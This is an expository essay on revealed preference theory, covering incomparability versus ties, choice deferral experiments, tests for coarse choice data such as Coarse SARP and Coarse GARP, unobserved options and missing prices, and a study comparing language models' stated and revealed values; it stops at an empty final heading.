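Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, quotes a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither because he could not choose. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. If the two had tied in his ranking, a dollar off one of them would have led him to buy it, but if he could not compare their merits, the discount would probably have made no difference.

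Limited perception can produce the same result as incomparability. Suppose someone prefers sweeter coffee but notices only differences of more than one gram of sugar. Cup x has no sugar, cup y has 0.8 grams and cup x⁺ has 1.2 grams. This person prefers x⁺ to x but cannot tell either from y. Replacing x with x⁺ does not settle the choice against y, although the person would rank all three cups by sweetness if they could taste the differences. Bouacida notes that his data cannot separate this kind of intransitive indifference, in its most general form, from incomplete preferences.

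Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by which options an agent would accept from different menus. An agent is indifferent between x and y if, whenever both are on a menu and it would accept one, it would accept the other too. It is indecisive if it would accept either from {x,y} but, from some larger menu, would accept one and reject the other.

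For example, suppose a shop sells two encyclopedias, x and y, and an agent would accept either. The shop then adds y⁺, a discounted copy of y. If x and y were tied, the agent would now accept only y⁺. If the agent cannot compare x with y or y⁺, it would accept x or y⁺ but reject y, because y⁺ is the same encyclopedia at a lower price. This second agent is indecisive between x and y by Eliaz and Ok's criterion, because it accepted both before but now accepts x and rejects y.

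This pattern violates WARP, even though the observer has the full choice sets. Eliaz and Ok therefore replace WARP with a weaker axiom. Their criterion also needs a menu from which the agent would choose differently depending on whether x and y tie or it cannot compare them. If x and y are the only options, the agent accepts both in either case. Gerasimou notes that Eliaz and Ok have to restrict the agent's preferences with a condition called "regularity" for the criterion to separate the two cases.

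Repeated choices can also provide evidence of incomparability. In another of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, an agent picks x half the time from each of {x,y} and {x,z}, but always picks y from {y,z}. If the mixed choices came from ties, x would tie with both y and z, although y is better than z. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more reasonable that the agent cannot compare x with y or z.

### Letting the agent defer or randomize

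Gerasimou models an agent that chooses an option only if it ranks that option at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. The agent therefore chooses when two options tie at the top, but defers when it cannot compare the two. The choices it does make satisfy WARP. If the agent never chooses either of two options when the other is available, an observer can infer that it cannot compare them.

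But people also defer because nothing on the menu is good enough, or because the menu is too long to think through. An observer can check for the first reason by offering each option alone, as with Schelling's encyclopedias. The second is likely if someone readily chooses from every pair but defers when all the options appear together. A small charge for deferring also helps, because someone who regards two options as equal can save the money by taking either. But the observer then sees only one pick again, which doesn't reveal the tie.

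Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022) ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews with five headsets, which gave 26 menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose a headset from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", at a cost of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. The experimenters later picked one menu for each person, who then had to make a final choice from it. One person in four received the headset they chose. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of the menus.

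In a sample of 282 people, 57% of those forced to choose satisfied both WARP and SARP, compared with 71% of those who could defer. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Random choices would almost never satisfy both axioms across all 26 menus, but would do so about 10% of the time on the menus where people who could defer made a choice. Subtracting these random pass rates leaves 57% and 61%, so much of the gap may come from the missing choices.

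A comparison within the forced group avoids this problem, because everyone in it chose from the same menus. Among the third of participants who scored lowest on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, 70% of those forced to choose were consistent, compared with 47% in the highest-scoring third. This fits the idea that some contradictions arise when people have to choose between options they cannot compare.

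It is uncertain why people deferred. In the first experiment, they could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid to learn more. But people deferred about as often in the second experiment, which did not allow this. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also excluded 58 people who deferred when a menu contained just one headset and waiting could gain them nothing. They acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

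Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006), whose design Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, combined deferral with small improvements. People could commit to a slightly improved lottery, commit to a slightly improved sum of cash, or wait up to a week to choose between the original lottery and cash. Someone who preferred one of the originals, or valued them equally, would do better to commit to an improved one. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore treated preferring to wait over making either commitment as a sign that the person found the originals incomparable. This is a better test than deferral alone, but someone who expected to learn something useful during the week might also have waited.

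The observer can also let the agent leave the choice to chance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that in an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019), half of the participants left the choice to chance more than once when choosing between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. In a follow-up, about a third of those who did so repeatedly were always willing to pay a little for it. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, since either option is as good as the draw. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) also found people who would pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. Choosing to randomize may therefore show a taste for randomizing rather than a tie or an inability to compare.

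### What forced choice conceals

A forced choice produces the same kind of record whether the agent prefers one option, ranks them equally, or cannot compare them. The table shows what each method would reveal about {x,y} if its assumptions held and any preference for x were large compared with the bonus or improvement.

| Method | Agent prefers x | x and y tie | x and y are incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
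| Force one choice | x | x or y | x or y |
| Pay a small bonus per option selected | x | Both | Both |
| Offer x against y⁺ | x | y⁺ | x or y⁺ |
| Charge a little for deferring | x | x or y | Defers |

Hidden ties can distort conclusions about a whole population. Bouacida imagines an island where half the people like vegetarian and four-cheese pizza equally and ham less. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally and vegetarian less. Four-cheese is a best option for everyone, but if 40% of all islanders happen to order vegetarian and 40% ham, four-cheese looks like the least popular pizza.

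Forced choice causes similar difficulties in studies of language models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models ranked highest when asked directly with those that guided their choices in dilemmas. The stated ranking came from asking each model which of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, should take priority, for every pair from a list of 16. The revealed ranking came from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, each with two actions supported by different values. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other.

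Mahajan and colleagues measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation varied widely between models. The researchers then added two answers, "equal preference" and "depends", to the direct questions only. They left these answers out of the ranking, and the correlation rose markedly across models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Forced answers to the direct questions had apparently mixed firm priorities with arbitrary picks.

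When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation between their stated and revealed values fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models gave so many neutral answers that few decisive choices remained to rank the values by, so the low correlation does not show that their stated and revealed values conflict. Versions of Mistral 3 8B, for example, were neutral in nearly every dilemma, while the Llama models mostly still chose an action. A forced choice would have produced a full ranking of all 16 values for every model, including those that hardly ever chose an action when they could answer neutrally.

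A neutral answer is ambiguous. "Equal preference" suggests a tie, while "depends" may indicate incomparability or just a question that leaves out relevant facts. A model could rank every fully described situation and still answer "depends" when asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness in general. Mahajan and colleagues counted both answers as neutral and penalized neither, so some may reflect a trained habit of avoiding commitment. Repeating the questions would not have helped, because they set the models to always give their most likely response. A small-improvement test would be more informative. The observer could make one action in a dilemma slightly better and see whether a model that had answered "equal preference" now chose it.

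## Testing when only part of the choice is recorded

The tests so far require the observer to know at least one option the agent picked from each menu. Sometimes the observer knows only that the pick was one of several options. Suppose a street has two restaurants, one serving fish and steak and the other pasta and curry. If an observer sees someone enter the first restaurant, the observer knows that this person chose fish or steak from the four dishes on the street, but not which one.

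Records like this are *coarse data*. Each observation is a pair (A,B), where A is the menu and B is a subset of A that contains the agent's choice. For the diner, A has four dishes and B has two. If B has only one option, the choice is fully observed, and if B is the whole menu, the observation gives no information about the choice.

*Coarse Revealed Preference* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of choices made in two stages, where the observer sees only the first. One is the restaurant example. In another, an agent chooses a plan for two dates, and the observer sees only what it does on the first date. B then contains every available plan that begins with that action.

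Tyson (2017), in *Rationalizability of menu preferences*, considers an observer who knows how someone ranks restaurants but never sees what they eat. If a restaurant is as good as its best dish, someone who prefers the Anchor to both the Bell and the Crown must also prefer it to any restaurant that serves only dishes available at the Bell or the Crown. Tyson proves that, for any number of restaurants, a ranking of dishes can explain a complete and transitive ranking of restaurants exactly when the restaurant ranking satisfies this condition. Usually more than one ranking of dishes can explain it.

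Data can also be coarse because the observer knows the pick only imprecisely. In a later version of their paper, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) mention researchers who know how much a household spends on broad categories of goods but not how it divides the money within each category. An observer who suspects recording errors can let B include options close to the recorded one. Researchers who study choice frequencies often group all unlisted options into a single "outside option", a case that *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) covers.

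### Why looking for cycles is not enough

We assume for now that the agent has a strict ranking. If the observer knows only that the agent picked x or y from {x,y,z}, then at least one of x and y ranks above z, but the observer can't tell which.

One way to test a coarse record is to try every possible combination of picks and check each for cycles. With 30 observations that each allow two possible picks, there are over a billion combinations.

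A quicker test treats each B as a single option and looks for cycles among these sets, but Hu and colleagues show with a three-budget example that it can miss a contradiction. The same can happen with short menus. Suppose the choice from {x,y,z} was x or y, the choice from {x,z} was z, and the choice from {y,z} was z. The first observation implies that x or y ranks above z, while the other two imply that z ranks above both. The test finds no cycle among the sets because neither two-option menu offered both x and y.

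### Fishburn's condition and Coarse SARP

An observation (A,B) *excludes* the options that are in A but not in B, because they cannot be best on A. Fishburn (1976), in *Representable Choice Functions*, found a condition that uses only these exclusions, called *partial congruence*. It requires that, for every nonempty finite collection of menus, at least one option from those menus belongs to the corresponding B for every menu in the collection that contains it.

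Hu and colleagues call essentially the same condition *Coarse SARP*. For every nonempty collection of observations, at least one option on their menus must escape exclusion by all of them:

⋃A ∖ ⋃(A ∖ B) ≠ ∅,

where both unions run over the observations in the collection. If every B contains a single option, this reduces to SARP.

Any record that comes from a strict ranking satisfies the condition. For any collection of observations, let x be the highest-ranked option across all their menus. Wherever x is available, it is the best option, so it is in B. Therefore, no observation in the collection excludes x.

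Conversely, if the record satisfies the condition, some strict ranking explains it. Fishburn proved this for any number of menus, provided every B is finite. When some B are infinite, Fishburn needed a stronger condition and proved the result only for countably many menus, leaving the general case open.

### Building the ranking from the top

For a finite record, Hu and colleagues prove the converse by constructing a ranking, and their procedure also serves as the test:

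1. List the options on the menus that no observation excludes. If there are none, the record fails.
2. Put these options next in the ranking, in any order among themselves.
3. Drop every observation whose menu contains one of them.
4. If any observations are left, go back to step 1 using only those. Otherwise, put the remaining options at the bottom in any order. The record passes.

Dropping these observations is safe because the ranking already explains them. Suppose a menu A contains some of the newly ranked options. It contains none from earlier rounds, since its observation would already have been dropped, so its best option is one of the new ones. The observation does not exclude that option, so the option is in B. The remaining menus contain none of the options ranked so far, so the next round is the same problem with fewer observations. If a round produces no candidates, the remaining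 observations violate Coarse SARP.

Each round removes at least one observation and at least one option, so the procedure needs no more rounds than there are observations or options, whichever is fewer. With 30 observations, it needs at most 30 rounds. Checking Coarse SARP directly would mean examining every collection of observations, and each new observation doubles the number of collections.

Suppose a record has three observations. The choice from {a,b,c} was a or b, the choice from {b,c} was c, and the choice from {a,c,d} was c or d.

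| Round | Menus left | Options excluded | Next in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a,b,c}, {b,c}, {a,c,d} | a, b, c | d |
| 2 | {a,b,c}, {b,c} | b, c | a |
| 3 | {b,c} | b | c |

Only b remains, so the ranking is d, a, c, b. Under this ranking, the best option is a on the first menu, c on the second and d on the third, which fits all three observations.

If we add a fourth observation, in which the agent chose a from {a,d}, it excludes d. The other three observations already exclude a, b and c, so no candidate is left for the top and the record fails.

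The new observation puts a above d, so d cannot be the best option on {a,c,d}. The choice from that menu was c or d, so it must have been c, which puts c above a. The choice from {b,c} puts c above b. So c is the best option on {a,b,c}, which contradicts the observation that the choice there was a or b.

Any three of the four observations pass the test, so checking them two or three at a time would not find the contradiction.

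### What every fitting ranking has in common

Many strict rankings may fit a record that passes, and the procedure produces only some of them. To find out whether every fitting ranking puts x above y, the observer can add a hypothetical observation in which the agent chooses y from {x,y}, then repeat the test. If the enlarged record fails, no ranking that fits the original record puts y above x, so all of them put x above y. If it passes, at least one puts y above x. Hu and colleagues adapt this idea from Varian.

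The fourth observation in the example can serve as such a test. Adding the choice of a from {a,d} made the record fail, so every ranking that fits the first three observations puts d above a. This can't be inferred from any one of those three observations, because their only menu with both options was {a,c,d}, where the agent might have chosen c.

The record also fails the test if we add a choice of c from {a,c} to the first three observations, so every ranking that fits them puts a above c. The agent chose c from {b,c}, so c ranks above b. The only strict ranking that fits is therefore d, a, c, b, even though two of the three observations are coarse.

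The observer needs the precise observation, the choice from {b,c}, to tell whether a ranks above c. Without it, the record would still pass if the observer added a choice of c from {a,c}, because the ranking b, d, c, a would fit.

### Which either-or evidence is easy to test

Either-or evidence can be very hard to test in general. Coarse observations are a manageable kind because each one amounts to a set of statements with the same simple form: every excluded option ranks below at least one option in B.

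de Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, study either-or evidence that comes from theories of imperfectly rational choice, including theories of limited attention. They show that an observer can test any collection of statements of the form "y ranks below something in this set" by building a ranking from the top, in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the data. If there are several candidates for the next place, it does not matter which one the observer takes first.

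Slightly different statements make the problem much harder. Suppose an observer knows that at least one of two log entries is correct, but not which. If one entry records a chosen over b and the other records c chosen over d, the observer knows only that a ranks above b or c ranks above d. With just one such statement, the observer can test each possibility in turn. But de Clippel and Rozen prove that testing arbitrary collections of such statements is NP-hard, so no method can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

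Planners face the same kind of problem when a job can't start until at least one of several other jobs is finished. In the ranking problem, an excluded option can't be placed until something in B has been placed. *Forcing Relations for AND/OR Precedence Constraints* (Möhring, Skutella and Stork, 1999) gives an algorithm that checks whether a set of waiting rules is feasible and finds which further rules follow from it. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the problem.

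### Coarse GARP: allowing ties

When the agent may have ties, the observer has to decide whether options outside B could also be among the best. Hu and colleagues' later version compares four standards for explaining a record, including the strong and weak standards for ordinary choice data:

| | No option outside B is best | Options outside B may also be best |
|---|---|---|
| Every option in B is best | Strong rationalization | Weak rationalization |
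| At least one option in B is best | Fishburn's standard | Coarse rationalization |

Under Fishburn's standard, allowing ties doesn't change the test, so coarse SARP remains the right condition. All the best options are in B, so however the observer breaks the ties, the single best option is still in B. Under coarse rationalization, total indifference explains every record, as it does under weak rationalization.

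Hu and colleagues add a third set to each observation to cover the cases in between. In an observation (A,B,D), at least one of the best options on menu A is in B, and D contains options the observer knows are not among the best, perhaps because the agent refused them. Any other option on the menu may or may not tie with the best.

It is necessary, but not sufficient, that every collection of observations has an option that is in some B and not in any D. Take the four observations that failed, and suppose the observer no longer knows whether the agent would also have accepted d from {a,d}. D is now empty for that observation, while for the other three it still contains everything outside B. No D contains d, so d looks like a candidate for the top. But the choice from {a,d} shows that a is at least as good as d. If d were among the best on {a,c,d}, a would be too, and the observer knows that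 a isn't.

*Coarse GARP* accounts for this kind of inference. For any collection of observations, the test starts a list with all the options in their D sets. Whenever the list contains every option in an observation's B, the test adds that observation's whole menu A, and it repeats this until the list stops growing. The condition holds if, for every nonempty collection, at least one option in some B stays off the list. In the example, the list starts with a, b and c. Since a is the only option in B for the menu {a,d}, the test adds d. Every option is now on the list, so the record still fails.

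To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a preference explains the record. For each observation in the collection, take one of the menu's best options that is in B, and let x be the best of the options taken. Then x is strictly better than everything in every D. If x is strictly better than everything in some B, it is strictly better than everything on that menu, because B contains one of the menu's best options. Everything that joins the list is therefore worse than x, so x never joins.

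The test again works from the top down. In each round, the observer draws up the list, ranks the options that are in the B sets but not on the list as tied, and drops the observations whose B set contains any of these options. With n observations, there are at most n rounds, and the list grows at most n times in each round.

Suppose the observer also doubts whether a was unacceptable on {a,c,d}, so that D is empty for this menu too. The list then contains only b and c. The procedure ranks a and d together at the top, followed by c and then b. This preference explains all four observations.

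Hypothetical observations also work when the agent may be indifferent between options. To test whether x is at least as good as y in every preference that fits the record, the observer adds ({x,y},{y},{x}), which makes y strictly better. To test whether x is strictly better in every such preference, the observer adds ({x,y},{y},∅), which makes y at least as good. In both cases, the answer is yes if the enlarged record fails the test.

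The record that just passed the test would fail if we added an observation implying that a is strictly better than d. So d is at least as good as a in every preference that fits the record. The choice from {a,d} already shows that a is at least as good as d, so the two must tie. If the agent has a complete and transitive preference, the observer can establish this tie without repeating the choice or paying the agent to name every acceptable option.

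### Purchases known only by category

For purchases, the observer can assume local non-satiation to get strict comparisons, as in GARP. Hu and colleagues adapt the test to consumers whose exact bundles are unknown. They call a purchase in a collection *dominated* if every bundle the consumer might have bought on that occasion meets at least one of two conditions: it would have cost less than the consumer spent on some occasion in the collection, or it was affordable on an occasion already found to be dominated. The *never-covered property* requires every nonempty collection to include a purchase that is not dominated. If the observer knows each bundle exactly, the property is the same as GARP.

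When linear equations and inequalities describe the possible bundles, as they do for category totals, testing n purchases requires solving at most n(n+1)(n+2)/6 linear problems. For 50 purchases, that is 22,100.

Hu and colleagues compare this test with the common practice of combining several goods into one. In their example, a consumer buys 1.5 units of the first good at prices (2, 2.5, 3.5) and spends 9 on the other two goods together, for a total of 12. Later, at prices (4, 3, 3), the consumer buys 3 units of the first good and spends 4.5 on the other two, for a total of 16.5.

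A researcher might treat the second and third goods as a single good priced at 3, their average price on each occasion. The bundles then appear to be (1.5, 3) and (3, 1.5). The second bundle would have cost 10.5 on the first occasion, and the first bundle would have cost 15 on the second occasion, so each was cheaper than the bundle the consumer bought then. The combined data therefore violate GARP.

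But the consumer may have spent the whole 9 on the second good, buying the bundle (1.5, 3.6, 0). At the later prices, this bundle would have cost 16.8, more than the 16.5 the consumer spent then. The later purchase is therefore not revealed preferred to the earlier one, so there is no cycle and the choices fit a preference. The apparent violation arose only because the researcher averaged the two prices.

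## Options the observer does not see

With coarse data, the observer knows the menu but not exactly what the agent picked. It is also common to know the choice but not the full menu. For example, a shop's records show what a customer bought, but not which items had sold out or what the customer could have bought next door.

### Omitted options and wrongly listed ones

Let A be the recorded menu and M the menu the agent actually had. Suppose the observer missed some options but listed none that the agent lacked, so A ⊆ M. Suppose also that the agent picks an option x in A. Since x is a best option in M, it is at least as good as everything in M, including everything in A. Every comparison the observer draws from the pick is therefore true. This includes strict comparisons, whether they come from ruling out ties or from known refusals.

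A consistent agent therefore still passes the test when the observer misses some options, but an inconsistent agent can pass too. The earlier record, in which the agent chose x from {x,y} and y from {x,y,z}, fails if the agent has no ties. But if the observer misses x on the second menu, the observer records the second choice as y from {y,z}, and the record passes.

Listing options that the agent never had is more dangerous. Suppose someone prefers the train to the bus and the bus to driving. They take the train on Monday, but a strike stops the trains on Tuesday, so they take the bus. An observer who doesn't know about the strike lists all three options on both days and finds a contradiction, unless the person likes the train and the bus equally. If the observer saw only Tuesday's trip, they would find no contradiction but would wrongly conclude that the person likes the bus at least as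 much as the train.

An observer who is unsure whether an option was available should therefore leave it out. Researchers often include it instead. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), the most common approach is to assume that everyone chose from the full list of feasible options, or from some known part of it. This assumption can change the results a great deal. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the share of buyers each of five brands would have if everyone considered all five. In one market, brand K ranks first with 29% when the researchers treat the menus as known, but fourth with 10% when they allow for unseen menus.

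Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, use the term "sufficient set" for a combination of observed choices that lies within the true, unseen menu. Using such sets is the statistical version of leaving doubtful options out. But when choices are partly random, how the observer selects the set also matters. Suppose an agent picks x and y equally often from {x,y}, and the observer records both options when the agent picks x but only y when the agent picks y. Every recorded option was available, yet the agent seems to choose x whenever it has both. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, found that one of their estimators was wrong for a related reason, and corrected it by requiring the sets to be "symmetric" among their elements.

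Omitted options can also mislead a robot that learns a person's goal from noisy choices. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated robots that assume people usually, but not always, choose the better options. The probability of a choice then depends on the value of every available option, so leaving one out changes how strongly the choice supports each possible goal. Robots that missed some of the person's options tended to become overconfident about the goal, while those that listed too many tended to be underconfident. The median loss in performance was zero for every kind of error. The largest losses came when the robot missed some of the person's options and listed others the person did not have, including the best option overall. In the most extreme case, the robot could infer the opposite of the person's goal.

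### Unlisted picks, refusals and changing options

Sometimes the agent chooses something not on the recorded menu. Suppose the observer lists tea and coffee, and a customer orders something else. If the observer learns that it was juice, they can add juice to the menu and conclude that the customer likes juice at least as much as tea and coffee. If they learn only that it was neither tea nor coffee, they cannot tell from the order how the customer ranks those two.

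Representing all unseen options by a single option called "other" can produce a false cycle. On Monday the customer chooses tea when the only other drink is juice. On Tuesday the café also has hot chocolate, and the customer chooses that over tea. The record shows tea chosen over "other" and then "other" chosen over tea, although the customer ranks hot chocolate first, tea second and juice third on both days.

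A refusal is also a choice, so "take nothing" belongs on the menu whenever the agent was free to refuse. But the result of refusing may change. Suppose someone refuses a lift home one evening when the buses are running, then accepts the same lift a week later when the buses have stopped and refusing would mean a long walk. These choices could seem inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know about the buses.

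A listed option can also change without the observer recording it. A traveller picks flight A over flight B one day, and B over A the next, when A has an unrecorded stopover. These choices fit a traveller who prefers the direct flight A to B, and B to A with a stopover. The observer has in effect listed the direct flight on a day when it was not available, so this is another case of a wrongly listed option.

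Labeling the two versions of flight A separately would remove the false cycle. But an observer who gives every option a new label on every occasion can never find a cycle, because no option appears twice. The test therefore requires some grounds for treating options on different occasions as the same.

### Observing only some of the goods

Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, worked out how much of the test survives when an observer records purchases of k goods but the consumer is choosing among k + 1. The answer depends on what the observer knows about the extra good:

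- If the observer knows how much of it the consumer bought each time, but not its price, the only restriction is that purchases made with the same amount of it satisfy GARP. If the amount is different every time, any record passes.
- If the observer knows its price each time but not the amount, any record passes. The same is true if the observer knows neither.

For example, suppose a consumer bought the bundle (1,2) at prices (1,2) and the bundle (2,1) at prices (2,1). Each time, the chosen bundle cost 5 and the other would have cost 4, so the purchases violate GARP. Now suppose the consumer also bought 1 unit of a third good on the first occasion and 2 units on the second. If the third good cost 3 per unit on the first occasion, the consumer spent 8 in total, and the second purchase would have cost 4 + 6 = 10 at the same prices. The consumer could not have afforded it, so the purchases no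 longer violate GARP.

Varian's proof of the first result uses the same idea. If the unseen prices are high enough, a purchase can be revealed preferred only to purchases with the same amount or less of the extra good. Any cycle would then contain only purchases with the same amount of that good, and GARP rules out such a cycle.

The proof of the second result works by choosing the unseen amounts instead. Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found a mistake in Varian's version. Varian made each purchase revealed preferred to the one before it, but this does not stop the earlier purchase from also being revealed preferred to the later one. Van Bruggen gives three purchases for which this happens, and proves the theorem by making the unseen amounts grow so quickly that no purchase is affordable on any earlier occasion.

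Varian's results are consistent with the rule that hidden extra options cannot cause a false failure, because here the observer has an incomplete description of each option, as with the flights. The bundle (2,1) was affordable on the first occasion, but (2,1) together with 2 units of the third good was not.

Limiting how much the consumer could have spent on the extra good can restore a test. In the example, the cycle disappears only if the third good cost more than 1 per unit on the first occasion. If the observer knows that the consumer spent at most 1 on it then, the record fails the test again. When the observer knows the amounts of the extra good and the spending limits, linear inequalities like Afriat's give an exact test. Varian also suggests measuring how serious a violation is by the smallest amount of hidden spending that would explain it.

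The more common solution is to assume *separability*, that is, that the consumer's ranking of the recorded bundles does not depend on the unrecorded goods. The consumer then buys the best recorded bundle they can with what they spend on recorded goods, so GARP applies as usual. Separability fails if, for example, milk is unrecorded and the consumer prefers cereal to toast only when they have milk. Since consumers nearly always buy something that the observer does not record, Varian concludes that the usual tests are tests of separability rather than of maximization.

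The extra "good" can also be a fact about the consumer, such as household size. Varian's first result then implies that, without separability, the observer can test purchases against each other only if they were made at the same household size.

### Comparing prices instead of bundles

Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, restore a test without assuming separability. They assume that the consumer's wealth and the prices of all unrecorded goods stay the same, then ask which prices the consumer would rather face.

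In one example, a consumer buys 6 units of gasoline and 3 of food when each costs 2 per unit, and later buys 5 of gasoline and 4 of food when gasoline costs 3 and food costs 1. The second purchase cost 19 but would have cost 18 at the earlier prices. The consumer was better off at the earlier prices because they could have bought the same things and had 1 left to spend on something else.

Prices pₛ are revealed preferred to prices pₜ if the bundle xₜ bought at pₜ would have cost no more at pₛ (pₛ·xₜ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), and strictly revealed preferred if it would have cost less. The *generalized axiom of price preference* (GAPP) rules out any chain in which each set of prices is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

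Deb and colleagues prove that GAPP holds exactly when the purchases maximize some function U(x,−e), where x is the recorded bundle, e is its cost, and U falls as e rises. Spending lowers U because it leaves less money for everything else. The proof adds an imaginary good with a price of 1 and assumes that the consumer spends the rest of a fixed sum on it. The recorded purchases satisfy GAPP exactly when the purchases with this extra good satisfy GARP. The fixed sum determines the unseen spending in this proof, whereas Varian's results allow it to take any value.

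Neither condition implies the other, as two of their examples show.

| First purchase | Second purchase | GARP | GAPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) at prices (2,1) | (0,1) at prices (1,2) | Passes | Fails |
| (2,1) at prices (2,1) | (0,2) at prices (1,4) | Fails | Passes |

In the first row, each purchase would have been cheaper at the other prices: 4 instead of 8, and 1 instead of 2. The consumer therefore seems to prefer each set of prices to the other, which violates GAPP. The data satisfy GARP because the consumer spent only 2 on the second occasion, when the first bundle would have cost 4. In the second row, the consumer could have bought the other bundle for strictly less on each occasion, which violates GARP. But the first bundle would have cost 6 instead of 5 at the second prices, so only the first prices are revealed preferred to the other set, and GAPP holds.

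A consumer with a consistent goal can still violate GAPP. Many people keep separate mental budgets for different kinds of spending, and a change in one of these budgets between purchases can cause a violation.

### Missing prices

Shopping records often include the price of a product only when someone buys it. *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (Crawford and Polisson, 2016) describes a typical shopper in a British panel who bought 2,901 different products over 207 days. Of the roughly 600,000 combinations of product and day, 98.4% had no recorded price. When a shopper does not buy a product, the observer cannot tell whether it cost too much or the shop did not have it.

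Crawford and Polisson show that the observer does not need to know. If a product was unavailable, a high enough price would also have led the shopper to buy none, so the test treats both cases as an unknown price. The record passes if some choice of positive values for the missing prices makes it satisfy GARP. An equivalent condition is that Afriat's inequalities have a solution when a positive vector ρₜ takes the place of λₜpₜ:

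uₛ ≤ uₜ + ρₜ·(xₛ − xₜ),

where the entry of ρₜ for each product bought at t equals λₜ times its price. The entries for the other products can be any positive numbers. The inequalities are still linear in the unknowns, so linear programming still works.

The observer can get the fewest comparisons by setting every missing price extremely high. A purchase is then revealed preferred only to affordable bundles made up entirely of products with recorded prices on that occasion. This follows the rule of leaving out any option that may not have been available.

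Choices can still fail the test when some prices are missing. In one example, a consumer buys (5,2,0) when the first two prices are (5,4), and (2,5,0) when they are (4,4). The price of the third product is missing both times, but neither bundle contains that product, so its price does not affect what they cost. On the first occasion, the consumer spends 33 when the other bundle would cost 30. On the second, both bundles cost 28. The purchases therefore violate GARP whatever the missing prices are.

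Researchers often fill in a missing price with what another customer paid. Crawford and Polisson give an example in which one set of guesses satisfies GARP and another violates it, so this practice can create a false violation.

Knowing only average prices raises a similar problem. Quah and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand*, consider an observer who knows how much each of many consumers spent on each good, but only the average price they paid for it. If the individual prices can take any values that give the observed average, a single utility function shared by all the consumers can explain any record. If each good's prices are instead spread around their average in the same way on every occasion, a shared utility function can explain the record exactly when each consumer's purchases, valued at the average prices, satisfy GARP.

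### Shares of a population

Some records show only what share of a population chose each option. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) shows that an observer who knows nothing about who faced which menu can explain almost any shares. A test becomes possible if the observer has partial knowledge, such as a best guess about the menus that is wrong in at most 10% of cases. The shares must then be a mixture of 90% that fits the best guess and 10% that may be almost anything.

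In other cases the observer knows the menus but not how often some of the options are chosen. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, give the example of an analyst who can infer from ticket revenue how many people take the bus or train, but not how many of the others walk and how many drive. They ask when the known choice frequencies fit random utility, meaning that a probability distribution over rankings of the options could produce them.

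If every share is known for every menu, the test is to calculate, for each menu D and each option x on it,

K(D,x) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| ρ(E,x),

where the sum runs over every menu E that contains D, and ρ(E,x) is the share of people who choose x from E. Under random utility, K(D,x) is the share who rank x above everything else on D but below everything outside it, so it cannot be negative. For example, the share who rank the train first and the bus second is the bus's share without trains minus its share with them. If more people took the bus when trains were also running, this would be negative and the test would fail.

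When some shares are missing, checking the values of K that the analyst can still calculate is not enough. Kono and colleagues add a second set of inequalities that compare sums of these values. They prove that the two sets together give an exact test, and that none of the inequalities is redundant. Their proof assumes that an analyst who has data for one menu also has data for every larger menu.

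The made-up shares below violate one of the additional inequalities. They come from towns that differ in which kinds of transport are available, and the analyst assumes that preferences are distributed the same way in every town.

| Other options | Take the bus where there is no train | Take the bus or train where there are both |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 50% | 60% |
| Driving | 50% | 60% |
| Walking and driving | 20% | 50% |

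In the first column, 50% rank the bus above walking, 50% rank it above driving, and 20% rank it above both. So 50 + 50 − 20 = 80% rank the bus above at least one of the two. The same calculation for the second column gives 60 + 60 − 50 = 70% who rank the bus or train above at least one of walking and driving. The second share cannot be smaller than the first, because everyone in the first group must also be in the second.

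If the analyst combined walking and driving into one "outside option", only the last row, where both are available, would be usable, and the contradiction would disappear.

If the known choice shares fit random utility, the theory also limits what the missing shares could be. Kono and colleagues tested this with data from 141 people who chose from every possible menu drawn from five lotteries. They hid the shares for two of the lotteries and calculated the range of values consistent with random utility. Without the theory, a hidden share could be anywhere from zero to everything the visible lotteries left over. The calculated ranges were much narrower, especially for larger menus. A few of the true shares fell slightly outside them because the original data did not fit random utility exactly.

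### An agent's tool log

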